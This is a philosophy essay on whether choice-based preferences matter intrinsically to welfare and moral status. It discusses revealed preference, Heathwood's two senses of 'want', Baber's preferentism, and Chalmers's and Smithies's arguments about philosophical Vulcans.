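# Whether choices matter in themselves: choice-based preferences and the argument from locked-in syndrome

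## What choice-based preferences are and what it means for them to matter

A choice-based preference consists in what a being chooses or would choose. A being prefers an apple to an orange in this sense if it takes the apple when it could have either, or would do so if it had to pick. Some theories of welfare hold that a being's life goes better for it when it gets what it chooses. On the opposing view, choices matter only because of the feelings, desires and judgements behind them. The disagreement affects how much weight to give to beings that can do very little. One argument in it concerns people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed.

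### Welfare, moral status and the welfare range

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life is going for the one living it. In everyday use the word mostly has to do with health, but philosophers use it for everything that is ultimately good or bad for a person, so someone in unending agony has negative welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the distinctive feature of welfare is that it concerns what is "good for" someone. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

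Something matters intrinsically if it counts for its own sake, and not only as a cause or sign of something else that counts. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* gives wealth as an example of something that has value only as a means. Something can also be good in itself but bad on balance. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Eating it is bad for him on balance, since the reaction will spoil much else that he wants, but getting the pie can still be good for him in itself.

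The same care is necessary with choice. Choosing is obviously useful. People who pick their own food mostly end up with food they like, and people whose decisions others override tend to feel frustrated or humiliated. A choice is also a sign, since a grocer learns something about a customer's tastes when she reaches for the apples. None of this shows that choice matters intrinsically. To test that, take two people whose feelings, desires and judgements are exactly alike and equally well served, and suppose that one of them gets what he chose while the other does not. If choice has weight of its own, the first man's life goes better. If choice is only a cause or a sign, their lives go equally well. (It is not easy to imagine such a pair in detail, which is itself a hint of how closely choice hangs together with the rest.)

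A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some reason to avoid for the animal's own sake, regardless of the consequences for others. According to the text *Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it has interests and moral agents have obligations about how to treat it that are based on those interests. A car can be valuable, and its owner may have a claim that nobody scratch it, but the car has no interests, so nobody owes it anything for its own sake.

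Beings with moral status may still differ in how much can go well or badly for them. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines an individual's welfare range as the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time. Multiplying this range by lifespan gives the individual's capacity for welfare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that human welfare ran from −50 to 50 and chicken welfare from −5 to 5. The human range would then be ten times as wide. If equal amounts of welfare count equally, no matter who has them, the wider range means only that more can be at stake in what happens to the human, not that the human matters more as an individual.

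How wide the range is depends on what counts as welfare. Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain, while a longer list might add acting autonomously, knowledge, friendship and meaningful work. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* gives the example of Tim, who is in extreme pain under torture but still has the other goods on the list, such as friends and knowledge. Those goods surely do not lift him above zero. So if pain and pleasure alone can take a person from −50 to 50, the other goods add less than 50, and the range grows from 100 to less than 150. If torture wipes out half of the other goods, the full set could be worth nearly 100 and the range could come close to 200. With a matching set of evils besides pain, such as violation, the range might be triple the hedonist one. Rethink Priorities thinks even that gives the other goods too much weight, but allows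 for a factor of ten to be cautious.

If getting what one chooses is good in itself, it adds to a person's welfare, so someone who can carry out many choices has more to gain and lose than someone who feels just as much but can carry out hardly any. The argument from locked-in syndrome starts from the intuition that this conclusion is false. The comparison assumes that the same theory of welfare applies to both people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most common view, though some philosophers have argued for separate theories for able-bodied and disabled people.

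### Four types of subjective welfare

A theory of welfare is subjective, in Heathwood's rough sense, if it holds that a good life depends on a person's attitudes towards what they get, and not on the nature of those things. On an objective theory, knowledge or friendship can be good for people who care about neither. Much of the appeal of subjective theories comes from the thought that it would be strange to call something good for a person who is entirely indifferent to it.

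There is more than one way for something to leave a person other than cold, however. It is useful to separate four:

1. Hedonic states: conscious feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant. The cause may be bodily, like a burn, or psychological, like a failure or a good joke.
2. Felt desires: experienced pulls towards something or away from it, such as hunger, craving, fear or disgust. They take hold of attention, so that a hungry person keeps noticing food.
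3. Belief-like preferences: judgements that something is good, bad, better or worse. Someone who judges a 10% chance of dying tomorrow to be better than a lifetime of severe chronic pain has one, and so does someone who thinks her life is going well as a whole.
4. Choice-based preferences: what a being chooses or would choose.

People usually choose what they desire, enjoy and think good. A woman who likes swimming looks forward to the pool, thinks swimming is good for her, and goes. But an addict may crave a drug intensely and take it even though he no longer gets any pleasure from it and believes it would be far better to stop.

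The psychologist Kent Berridge, whom Heathwood cites, argues that "wanting" can be active without "liking", and that this helps to explain addiction. Liking can also persist without wanting, as in people who would still enjoy things but have lost the motivation to seek them. However, the philosopher Adam Shriver has argued that the unpleasantness of physical pain and the urge to be rid of it do not separate, in humans or in rats.

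People do not always choose what they crave. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes a smoker who resolves to quit. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, knows that they cause cancer, and does not smoke. He does what he judges best and is miserable. So we cannot infer a person's cravings or judgements from his choices unless we know which of the two prevailed. Anyone who uses one type of welfare to measure another will sometimes misjudge how large a benefit or harm is, and sometimes mistake one for the other. Worse, they would leave out any being that has only the unmeasured type. If only judgements counted, for example, an animal that suffers but makes no judgements about value would be left out.

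### Which choices count

Choice is on the list largely because of economics. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, especially when one person's must be weighed against another's. Economists therefore came to see welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from what people chose. Preferences inferred this way are usually called revealed preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the historical reason desire theories now dominate. Heathwood describes an intermediate step, in which the economist A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still believed that welfare consists of states of consciousness and looked to desires and money to measure it indirectly. Later economists dropped the belief about consciousness but kept the measure, and so came to treat satisfying preferences as welfare itself rather than as a sign of it. The dispute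 over choice is mostly about whether that change was legitimate. As Heathwood remarks, that a theory makes welfare easier to measure is no indication that the theory is true.

If choice is to have any chance of mattering intrinsically, it has to mean more than behaviour. Electrons repel one another. If behaving as though one favoured an outcome were enough for a preference, electrons would prefer to be apart, and physicists who push them together would be thwarting them. Hardly anyone will worry about that. The definition therefore covers actual and hypothetical choices, but only those that meet some further condition:

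- the choice is under voluntary control;
- reasons of which the being is conscious drive it, at least in part;
- it follows a conscious intention or a conscious plan.

A defender of choice may insist on any one of these, or on several together, so there are many possible definitions, some much stricter than others. All are narrower than Heathwood's definition of a behavioural desire, which is a mere disposition to act so as to bring something about.

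Reflexes meet none of the conditions. When someone touches a hot stove, her hand pulls back before she decides anything, so the movement reveals no choice-based preference. If she then feels the burn hurting and decides to hold it under cold water, that is a choice, because she has a conscious reason for the act and controls it. Learned responses that occur without awareness don't count either. The psychologists Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge reported in 2004 that a glimpse of a happy or an angry face, too brief for people to notice, can alter how much they later drink. The drinker raises the glass voluntarily, but she is not conscious of the face's influence, so under the condition about conscious reasons the extra sips are not evidence of what she prefers.

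The addict is a harder case. His craving is a conscious reason for taking the drug, and he may plan carefully how to get it, so he meets two of the conditions. Whether he has voluntary control depends on how one understands compulsion, and people who agree about everything he feels and thinks may disagree about that. This is awkward for a theory on which choices matter intrinsically, because the same act would count towards his welfare on one version of the definition but not on another.

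A choice-based preference also differs from the value of choosing for oneself. Some objective theories include autonomy, which is living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, among the things that are good for people. Autonomy concerns the activity of choosing, whereas a choice-based preference concerns whether the outcome matches what a being chose or would choose. If a woman's friend happens to order her the dish she would have picked, she gets what she would have chosen without exercising any autonomy. If she orders it herself and the kitchen has run out, she may exercise her autonomy fully and still not get what she chose. The main attempts to rescue choice-based theories depend on how to treat a being that would choose but cannot act.

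### Adding to welfare and being enough for it

"Do choices matter?" combines two questions. The first is whether choice adds anything to the welfare of a being that also feels and judges, as humans do. The second is whether choice alone would be enough to give a being welfare or moral status.

The answers can differ. Some philosophers hold hybrid theories, on which a good benefits people only if they also enjoy it or want it. A similar theory of choice would imply that getting what one chose adds something to a life that already contains enthusiasm, but does nothing for a being incapable of enthusiasm. The opposite combination is odder but coherent. Perhaps a being that could only choose would count for a little, while in humans choice merely repeats what their desires and judgements already express, so counting it too would count the same thing twice.

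Whether choice is enough is also easy to confuse with whether feeling is necessary. In *Agential value*, Nicolas Delon discusses philosophical Vulcans, imaginary beings that are conscious and have goals and projects but feel no emotion, pleasure or pain. He reasons that if things can go well or badly for such beings, then it would be wrong to treat them in certain ways for their own sake, and moral status does not fundamentally depend on the capacity to feel. Even if he is right, it does not follow that choice is enough, because a Vulcan may judge that its projects are worth pursuing, and such a judgement is a belief-like preference. To isolate choice, we would have to imagine a being that lacks these judgements as well as feelings.

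Tentatively, choice-based preferences seem to matter little or not at all intrinsically, while each of the other three types plausibly does. Without feelings, pulls or judgements, it is hard to name any reason a chooser could have for wanting one outcome over another, or to say what the chooser would lose if somebody spoiled the plan. This is an intuition about a strange case, and people who prize self-direction may not share it.

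One might go further and object that choice does not belong on the list at all, because choices simply result from the other three types. On this view, choices seem important because they are what outsiders can observe, and even reporting one's feelings is a choice. (This is a little too strong, since outsiders can also see a wince, which nobody chooses.) The usual reply is that the four types are distinct, because they can conflict and there could be beings that have some without the others. When more than one type matters, such conflicts make it unclear what is best for a person.

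The reply shows that the types of preference are distinct, but it gives less support to the importance of choice than to that of the other types. The addict chooses against his judgement and the smoker against his craving, so choice is different from both. But in each case the choice matches one of the other types of preference, as it would if it were merely a result of that preference. To show that choice matters in itself, one would need an example of a choice that no feeling, desire or judgement supports, and a reason to think that preventing it would still be bad for the chooser.

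## Choosing something and being attracted to it

People who equate welfare with getting what one chooses usually have in mind ordinary people, who feel and judge as well as choose. The view sounds natural when applied to such people. A man who picks the window seat and gets it is usually better off than if he had got the aisle. But he also likes looking out, so it is not clear that picking the seat adds to the benefit.

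### Why one might count choices

The strongest version of the view is the revealed-preference approach in economics. In *On Sense and Preference*, the philosopher James Fanciullo attributes to it the claims that people always choose what they most prefer and that getting what they prefer is what makes them better off. Together, these claims imply that every choice shows what makes the chooser better off. If a shopper takes apples when oranges cost the same, she prefers apples, so the apples make her better off. The economist David Winch, whom Heathwood cites, stipulated that someone "in a chosen position" counts as better off.

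Fanciullo suspects that the only reason to hold this view may be that it makes welfare measurable, which is what first drew economists to choices. That is a little unfair, because the view can also be motivated by respect for people's own judgments about their lives. The economist John Harsanyi defended a principle of preference autonomy, on which only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately settle what is good for him. When a man spends his Sunday repairing a motorbike, it is hard to see what would entitle an official to declare that a concert would have been better for him. However, the man's enthusiasm for the motorbike is as much his own as his choice of it, so respect for his verdict does not favour choice over his other attitudes. The right to decide also does not make every decision good for the person who makes it. For example, people have a right to climb dangerous mountains,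 but some of them would have been better off not climbing.

The philosopher Harriet Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, defends a more careful version, which she calls preferentism. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose, not a feeling. Someone prefers x to y if, as a rational agent, she would choose x over y after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. These preferences are always comparative, so Baber's account covers what makes people better off, not what makes them well off. Suppose a woman stays in an abusive marriage because her only alternative is begging in the street. On this account, she is badly off, but she is better off than she would be on the street because she prefers abuse to destitution. Baber holds that only the satisfaction of preferences has intrinsic value, and that even rationality and autonomy are valuable only insofar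 as they help people satisfy their preferences.

Baber's best argument concerns people who have stopped yearning for what they cannot have. She describes herself as a dieter who has trained herself out of craving crusty bread and stinky cheese. She would still choose them if they didn't make her gain weight, and a treatment that fixed her metabolism would make her better off than her serenity does. She says the same about poverty. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who hauls bricks at a kiln for very low wages and doesn't waste energy getting upset about it. If felt yearning were all that counted, a better job would apparently do nothing for Jayamma. Baber answers that Jayamma would readily take one if anybody offered it, so she prefers it and is worse off without it.

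This is a good argument against counting only the cravings a person has now, but a weaker one for choice, because both people would benefit in other ways. Baber would enjoy the cheese, and Jayamma would have more money and presumably less back pain. To test whether the disposition to choose matters in itself, we can imagine a dieter who would pick the cheese but would not enjoy it, look forward to it, or think it worth having. The metabolic treatment would seem rather pointless for that dieter.

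### Two senses of "want"

Heathwood thinks that much of the appeal of choice-based theories depends on an ambiguity. He starts with a case from Justin Gosling's *Pleasure and Desire*. Gosling has worked indoors all morning and longs for fresh air and the smell of country flowers. As he gets up to go out, a note arrives from an acquaintance who relies on him for company and has become deeply depressed. Gosling reluctantly spends the afternoon with him. If asked, he would say he had really wanted to go for a walk and had not wanted to make the visit at all.

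Heathwood imagines a reader who finds this absurd. The reader argues that nobody forced Gosling to go, and that he chose the visit when he could have had his walk, so he must have wanted the visit more. Both claims seem true, yet they contradict each other if "want" has only one meaning. Parfit gives a shorter example of the same ambiguity. Two friends are planning a day together, and one tells the other that he doesn't want them to do what he wants, he wants them to do what she wants, and she will understand him.

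In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they tend to pursue, given their beliefs. Anyone who does something voluntarily must have wanted to do it, and wanted it more than the alternatives. The strength of the desire depends on hypothetical choices. If a person has five options, the one she would take is by definition the one she wants most. The one she would take if that were unavailable is the one she wants second most, and so on.

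In the genuine-attraction sense, people want what they find appealing. They feel some enthusiasm for it and tend to view the prospect with pleasure. They can voluntarily do things they don't desire in this sense, and can refuse what they desire most. The strength of the desire is how much the thing appeals to them. One person may therefore be desperate for the thing she wants most while another is barely interested in the thing he wants most.

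Genuine attraction is broader than bodily urges. People can feel such attraction to getting a job offer or to their candidate winning an election. Heathwood also resists the idea that genuine attraction is just a behavioural desire with a warm feeling added, because he thinks the appeal is part of how the person relates to the thing. But his argument doesn't require two separate mental states. Hume wrote of calm and violent passions, and suggested that a passion's influence on the will need not match its violence. Heathwood says he could make all his points about a single state with both magnitudes, as long as either can be zero.

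Fanciullo uses this distinction to explain where the revealed-preference approach goes wrong. The approach relies on the claims that people always choose what they most prefer and that getting what they prefer makes them better off. The first claim is true only in the behavioural sense of "prefer", where it is true by definition. The second is plausible only if preferring something means being genuinely attracted to it. Someone who loathes the dentist but goes anyway prefers going only in the behavioural sense. Since no single kind of preference makes both claims true, the fact that someone chose something doesn't show that it makes them better off.

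That diagnosis assumes that behavioural preferences do not themselves contribute to welfare. Fanciullo points out that a person may behaviourally prefer ten minutes of torture to twenty, but getting the ten minutes does him no good in itself. Baber can easily reply that the ten minutes leave him better off than the twenty would have, which is all her theory implies. She needs a different reply when someone chooses the option that seems worse for him.

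### Choosing against one's own interests

In Heathwood's clearest example, two friends have eaten all but one slice of a pizza, and both badly want it. One of them lies that he is full and lets the other have it. He craves the slice all evening, but he never changes his mind, because he thinks giving it up was right and selfless. He got the outcome he chose and would choose again. If that made it the best outcome for him, he would have been serving his own interests, and his act would hardly have been a sacrifice. On Heathwood's theory, he is worse off because he gave up the thing that appealed to him.

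In most real cases, the giver would also find his friend's enjoyment somewhat appealing, and he might feel guilty if he took the slice. Heathwood accepts that, with enough sympathy and guilt, giving it away could be best for the giver. This seems right, and it makes Heathwood's view more flexible than a rule that moral choices never benefit the chooser.

Much earlier, Sen (1977) argued in *Rational Fools* that economists make the same mistake about human motivation in general. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) explains that his argument rests on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person moved by sympathy suffers when others suffer, so relieving them also makes him feel better. A person moved by commitment may choose what he thinks he ought to do while expecting another option to be better for himself. His choice is then evidence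 of his principles but can mislead us about his welfare. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen writes that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for the distinctions between his interests, his welfare, what he thinks should be done and what he actually does. Sen complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent all four.

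A choice can also be bad for the chooser when no one else is involved. At every moment of his month without cigarettes, Heathwood's smoker gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke. If choices measured welfare, he would be having an excellent month. He himself would call it a month he never wants to repeat. It is natural to reply that the benefit comes later, when he doesn't get cancer, so Heathwood adds a twist: at the end of the month the man dies of an unrelated aneurysm. There is no later benefit, and we can see that the month was simply bad for him. (Some philosophers would reply that he wouldn't have resisted had he known he was about to die, and count only informed preferences.)

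Another reply is that the smoker wants to abstain only as a means to staying healthy, and that only things wanted for their own sake count. Heathwood is not sure this restriction is right. A father may long to see top marks on his son's report card, and seeing them seems good for him, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to. The restriction also wouldn't handle the pizza example, since the giver may value his friend's getting the slice for its own sake.

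These examples refute the idea that choices measure welfare, but they do not show that getting what one chose is worth nothing. In each example the chooser also gives up something he craves, and the intuition is only that he is worse off on balance. Suppose that getting what one chose is worth 1 and the slice of pizza is worth 10. The man who gives the slice away then loses 9 instead of 10, and our intuitions are probably too imprecise to detect the difference. Someone who thinks choice matters a little, alongside pleasure and attraction, can therefore agree with Heathwood about all of these cases.

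### Cases where little else is at stake

Other examples come closer to isolating what a person is disposed to choose. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he doesn't want to hear music or news. Quinn could not see how this state gave him even a slight reason to turn on radios. He was criticizing a theory of reasons, but Heathwood extends the point to welfare, because if turning on a radio benefited this "Radio Man," he would have a reason to do it.

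Nearly everyone will agree that Radio Man gains nothing by turning on radios, but it is doubtful that he is choosing in the relevant sense. He has a behavioural desire, since he tends to turn on radios, but Quinn mentions no conscious reason or plan behind it. A defender of choice-based preferences can therefore dismiss his case, like those of reflexes and electrons, as not involving choice. Suppose we gave him a plan, such as switching on every radio in the county before Christmas. He would then seem more like an eccentric hobbyist, and it would be less obvious that he gains nothing by succeeding. That may be because we can't help imagining that he cares about the project, and so is attracted to it as well as choosing it.

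Parfit imagines offering to make someone's life go better by injecting him with an addictive drug. The man will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and Parfit will supply as many as he needs. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes extremely painful if he doesn't fulfill it within an hour. The injection itself doesn't feel like much, but he at least has a sensible reason to take it, which is to avoid the pain. If each fulfilled desire adds to welfare in proportion to its strength, the man gains enormously, yet few people would accept the offer.

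Heathwood thinks the addict wants the drug only behaviourally, so getting it does him no good. If the injections appealed to him every morning, Heathwood thinks they would benefit him. The case has none of the usual harms of addiction, such as growing doses, illness, or neglected work, so it would be more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby that he comes to love.

Yet there is a simpler explanation of why the addict gains nothing. He takes the drug to avoid pain that he would not face if Parfit had left him alone, so the injection leaves him no better off than he was before the addiction. Baber could accept this explanation. Given the addiction, the addict is better off with his daily dose than without it, but he would not choose the addiction over his old life, so the addiction does not make him better off. Someone who thinks that only choice matters can therefore reject Parfit's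 offer, as long as she compares whole outcomes instead of adding up fulfilled desires.

The example of Lois and the dinosaur, which Heathwood adapts from Fred Feldman, compares two days that differ only in one desire. On the first day, Lois is taking some children around a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. She calmly agrees, and so forms a desire not to be eaten by one, which is fulfilled. She feels neither fear nor relief, because she knows that dinosaurs are extinct. On the second day, she hears no such remark and never thinks about the matter, so she doesn't form the desire. Intuitively, she is no better off on the first day.

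Counting hypothetical choices makes the problem worse. Lois would give up more to stay out of a dinosaur's jaws than to get almost anything else she wants that day. If a desire's strength depends on what she would choose, the new desire is one of her strongest, and overhearing the visitor should have been extremely lucky for her. But she hardly cares about it at that moment, so the desire has almost no strength if strength depends on how much she cares. If she began to think the skeleton might come alive, she would care intensely, and on Heathwood's theory her escape would then be a real benefit.

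This is a strong objection to any theory on which people benefit from forming behavioural desires and having them fulfilled. It doesn't apply to Baber's theory, on which people can have a preference without having formed it. Her example is a student who has never heard of Sanskrit, but would choose it over Spanish if she knew about it, and so already prefers it. In the same way, before Lois walked into the museum, she already preferred not to end up inside a dinosaur. Both days fulfil that preference, so neither is better. The theory does imply that everyone has countless idle preferences about things that have never crossed their minds, but that seems harmless as long as the theory only compares outcomes.

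We still need a case in which someone clearly makes a choice and almost nothing else is at stake. The pizza giver and the smoker choose deliberately, but they also give up things they crave. Radio Man and Lois have almost nothing else at stake, but neither clearly makes a choice. The dutiful visit comes closest. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, thinks that whether someone who acts purely from duty succeeds or fails seems to have no immediate effect on his welfare. Suppose two men set off with equally heavy hearts to see equally depressed friends. One arrives, but the other is stranded when his train breaks down. Suppose also that neither man enjoys anything he would otherwise have missed, and that the stranded man is neither relieved nor annoyed. The friend he was going to see has lost something, but it is much less clear that the stranded man has.

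If that is right, a deliberate choice, made for conscious reasons, can succeed without benefiting the chooser. People who believe that achieving one's aims is good in itself may disagree. Both men also judged the visit to be the right thing to do, so the example counts against the importance of some judgements as well as of choices. Pallies accepts this. He describes Eva, whose parents taught her that walking to work through the park is better than walking through the city. She believes it, values the walks and thinks they are good for her, but takes no pleasure in them. Pallies says she would lose nothing if her belief gradually faded.

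The example of Eva is less convincing than that of the visit, because she adopted her opinion without thinking about it. Someone who had reflected on her life and concluded that it was going well might lose something if that stopped being true, whatever she felt. The man on the train judged that he owed his friend a visit, not that the visit would be good for him. One can hold that judgements about one's own life, but not judgements about duty, matter to welfare. A defender of choice may want to make the same distinction.

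### Counting only some choices

The simplest way to draw the line is to count only choices that concern the chooser's own life. Henry Sidgwick, discussing the desire theory in *The Methods of Ethics*, considered only what a man desires for himself and not benevolently for others. Mark Overvold later proposed a precise test, on which a desire counts towards a person's welfare only if what she desires could not be the case at a given time unless she existed then. The giver's wish that a friend get a slice of pizza would not count, because the friend could get one whether or not the giver existed.

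Heathwood replies that this excludes too much. Some people want their team to win more than anything else. The team can win without them, so on Overvold's test the victory does them no good, which is hard to believe. Nobody would deny that their pleasure in the victory is part of their own good merely because the match is not about them. The same goes for parents who long for their children to do well.

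The reply is decisive against anyone who thinks welfare consists only in satisfying self-regarding desires. It is less of a problem for pluralists, who think choice is only one of several things that matter. Football fans hope for a result they do not choose, and they are overjoyed when it comes. A pluralist can explain the benefit by the fans' attraction to the result and their pleasure in it, and still hold that choices count only when they concern the chooser's own life.

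A bigger problem is that the restriction excludes too little. It allows the smoker's choice, which is entirely about himself. Heathwood also quotes Robert Adams on a person who, out of love of human dignity, refuses to abase herself, though she loses a great deal by it and no one else benefits. She could not refuse if she did not exist, so her choice passes Overvold's test, although it makes her life worse. Even the pizza giver's choice passes if he chose to act selflessly and not just to feed his friend.

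One could instead exclude choices based on their motives. In earlier work, Baber denied that choices made from felt moral obligation reveal preferences, while admitting that moral and non-moral motives may be hard to tell apart. This excludes the choices in the pizza and visit examples. But some people care passionately about justice, and it seems wrong to say that a just outcome could never be good for them. They differ from the man with the sinking heart in their enthusiasm, which is Heathwood's point.

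Parfit answers the addiction case by counting only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. A person may prefer a life with fewer fulfilled desires, as most of us prefer our present lives to one with a daily injection. A defender of choice can accept this answer instead of Heathwood's explanation, because global preferences can be about which life one would choose.

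However, people can also choose between whole lives for moral reasons. Heathwood imagines someone who sees a runaway trolley heading for five workers and diverts it onto himself, because each of them matters as much as he does. He prefers the life that ends there, but it is surely not the better life for him. A theory that adds up desires over time explains this easily, since death deprives him of everything he would have gone on to want and get. But the same adding up gave the wrong answer about the addict. Heathwood compares the two cases to Scylla and Charybdis, because the obvious way to get one right makes the theory get the other wrong.

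Heathwood raises two more doubts about global preferences. First, some people, and presumably many animals, never think about their lives as wholes, yet their lives can still go well or badly. Second, he cites Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who question why a preference about one's whole life should always overrule the particular desires that conflict with it. Parfit's proposal may be right about the addict, but it would be strange to make it the whole theory of welfare.

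### How much a choice would be worth

Even if getting what one chooses adds something to welfare, we would still need to know how much, and choices alone are a poor guide to that. We can rank a person's options by asking what she would pick, and then what she would pick if that were unavailable, but the ranking doesn't show how strongly she prefers one option to another. Economists can infer the relative strength of her preferences from her choices between gambles. But the resulting scale has no natural zero, and we can't tell from it whether one person's unit is as large as another's.

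In a case from Pallies, two violinists are about to play at a party, and both would choose an attentive audience over an inattentive one. The first is a beginner who expects people to ignore her and would be thrilled if they listened. The second is a star who takes attention for granted and would be furious without it. Their rankings are the same, but the rankings don't capture how good or bad each outcome would be for them. Attention would be very good for the beginner and its absence hardly bad, while for the star its absence would be very bad and its presence nothing special.

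Baber accepts that her theory can only rank options as better or worse. She adds that a preference ranking has no top or bottom unless we restrict the options, because things could always be better or worse. This is enough for her purposes, since she wants to know which of two policies would leave poor women better off. But a ranking with no end points and no measure of the distance between options does not give us a welfare range. Anyone who argues that a being has more at stake because it can carry out more choices therefore needs some other measure of how much each choice matters.

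Attraction comes in degrees, but it is hard to observe. Fanciullo warns that people are often wrong about their own feelings, and he thinks choices are too weakly linked to genuine preferences to count as evidence of them. The second claim seems exaggerated. A customer who buys the same apples every week may be buying them for her mother, but she probably likes them.

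## Beings that choose but feel nothing

The man stranded on the train may lose nothing by missing his visit, but other things can certainly go well or badly for him. His case can therefore tell us only whether choice adds to the welfare of someone who has welfare anyway. To find out whether choice alone would be enough for welfare or moral status, we have to imagine beings that choose as people do but lack other parts of human psychology. Four such beings, in rough order of how much they lack, are:

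1. Phenumb, a character whom the philosopher Peter Carruthers introduced in 1999. He feels pain, but success gives him no satisfaction and failure doesn't upset him.
2. The philosophical Vulcans that Delon discusses. They lack all good and bad feelings, but they judge some things to be important and pursue them for that reason.
3. Heathwood's chess player, which has the goal of winning but isn't invested in it. Winning doesn't excite it, and it doesn't mind losing.
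4. A being with choices alone. It consciously considers alternatives, makes plans and carries them out, but nothing feels good or bad to it, nothing attracts or repels it, and it doesn't believe that anything matters.

We can assume that all four are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be them. They partly or wholly lack affect, which covers pleasure, pain, emotions and other experiences that feel good or bad. Carruthers argues that Phenumb has moral status. Even people who think that only feelings count can agree with him, because Phenumb can be in pain, so the Vulcans are a better test of whether only feelings count.

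### The case for Vulcans

Jeremy Bentham asked of animals, "Can they suffer?", and Peter Singer has held that a being has no interests unless it can suffer or enjoy things. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers uses "affective sentientism" for the view that moral status requires experiences that feel good or bad, and considers it almost obviously false. He is inclined to think that a being must be conscious to have moral status, but doesn't need to have experiences of that kind.

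Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans have no emotions, unlike the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who have emotions but have learned to control them. A philosophical Vulcan would never get angry or eat something merely because it was delicious. But it might want to advance science or help its neighbours because it judges these things to be important, and it might even look after its own interests. Chalmers knows of no human like this. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel pain and has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences.

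Suppose a runaway trolley will kill either one ordinary human or five Vulcans. Chalmers is sure that we should not kill the five Vulcans to save the human. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive. If we had to choose between one human and one Vulcan, the joy or suffering in the human's future might decide which one to save. But he thinks killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human, and far worse than killing a chicken.

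Chalmers reacts differently to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like humans but aren't conscious. He would save one conscious human rather than five zombies. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, and says that in practice he would kill the chicken. This is partly caution, because he has doubts about zombies that he doesn't have about the Vulcans. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken.

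Chalmers also has an argument for people who don't share his intuition about the trolley. He imagines humans whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If they matter about as much as other people, it is puzzling why losing those faint feelings would make an enormous moral difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter much less than people with a wide one. Chalmers thinks that view is obviously false and monstrous.

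This argument works well against anyone who thinks that the seriousness of killing someone depends only on how strongly they can feel. It works less well against someone who distinguishes moral status from welfare range. She can say that people with faint feelings have less pleasure and pain at stake but the same status as everyone else, while a being with no feelings has nothing at stake and no status. Her view makes a great deal depend on a small difference, but so does Chalmers's, since the dimmest possible experience is not very different from none. He can soften the boundary by giving barely conscious beings only partial moral status. She can't easily do the same for beings with barely any feelings, because some of them might be people.

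If Vulcans have moral status, we still need to know whether it comes from their thinking, judging or acting. Chalmers distinguishes cognitive consciousness, roughly the experience of thinking, from agentive consciousness, the experience of acting. He is reasonably confident that either is enough on its own for moral status. If he is right about agentive consciousness, a being that consciously chose and acted would have moral status whatever else it lacked.

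However, his examples support the moral importance of thought much better than that of choice. He describes pure thinkers, who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no sensations, affect or motivation to act. He thinks killing one would be comparable to killing an ordinary human. He gives no matching example of a being that experiences acting but doesn't think. He is somewhat attracted to the view that consciousness of any kind gives a being partial moral status and that cognitive consciousness gives it full status. On that view, the being with choices alone would have full status because it consciously thinks about its plans, and it would keep that status if it stopped planning and thought only about geometry.

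Chalmers thinks the issue may become practical, because AI systems could perceive and think consciously before they have any affect. If affect isn't necessary for moral status, people who treat such systems as tools may be causing a moral catastrophe. He therefore urges extreme caution about building any system that might be conscious.

### Acting for reasons without feeling anything

Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, agrees that it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save time on a commute, but denies that this shows the Vulcan has moral status. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great work of art for that reason, and he thinks those matter morally only because of how they affect beings with welfare. Chalmers replies that even if the Vulcan's death makes no difference to anyone else, killing it still seems about as bad as killing a human.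 This is a good reply, because hardly anyone would feel that way about destroying a painting that nobody would ever see.

But Smithies also doubts that people imagine Vulcans correctly. To imagine one, we have to take away more than bodily pleasures and pains. He borrows Fred Feldman's example of a motorcyclist who, after an accident, has taken an anaesthetic so strong that he has no sensations, yet is pleased to be alive. A Vulcan couldn't feel pleased to be alive, eager to see the result of an experiment, or relieved when its child recovered from an illness. Someone who pictures a dedicated scientist with a flat voice has probably left some of these feelings in. That is a reason to trust the trolley intuition less, though it doesn't give us the opposite intuition.

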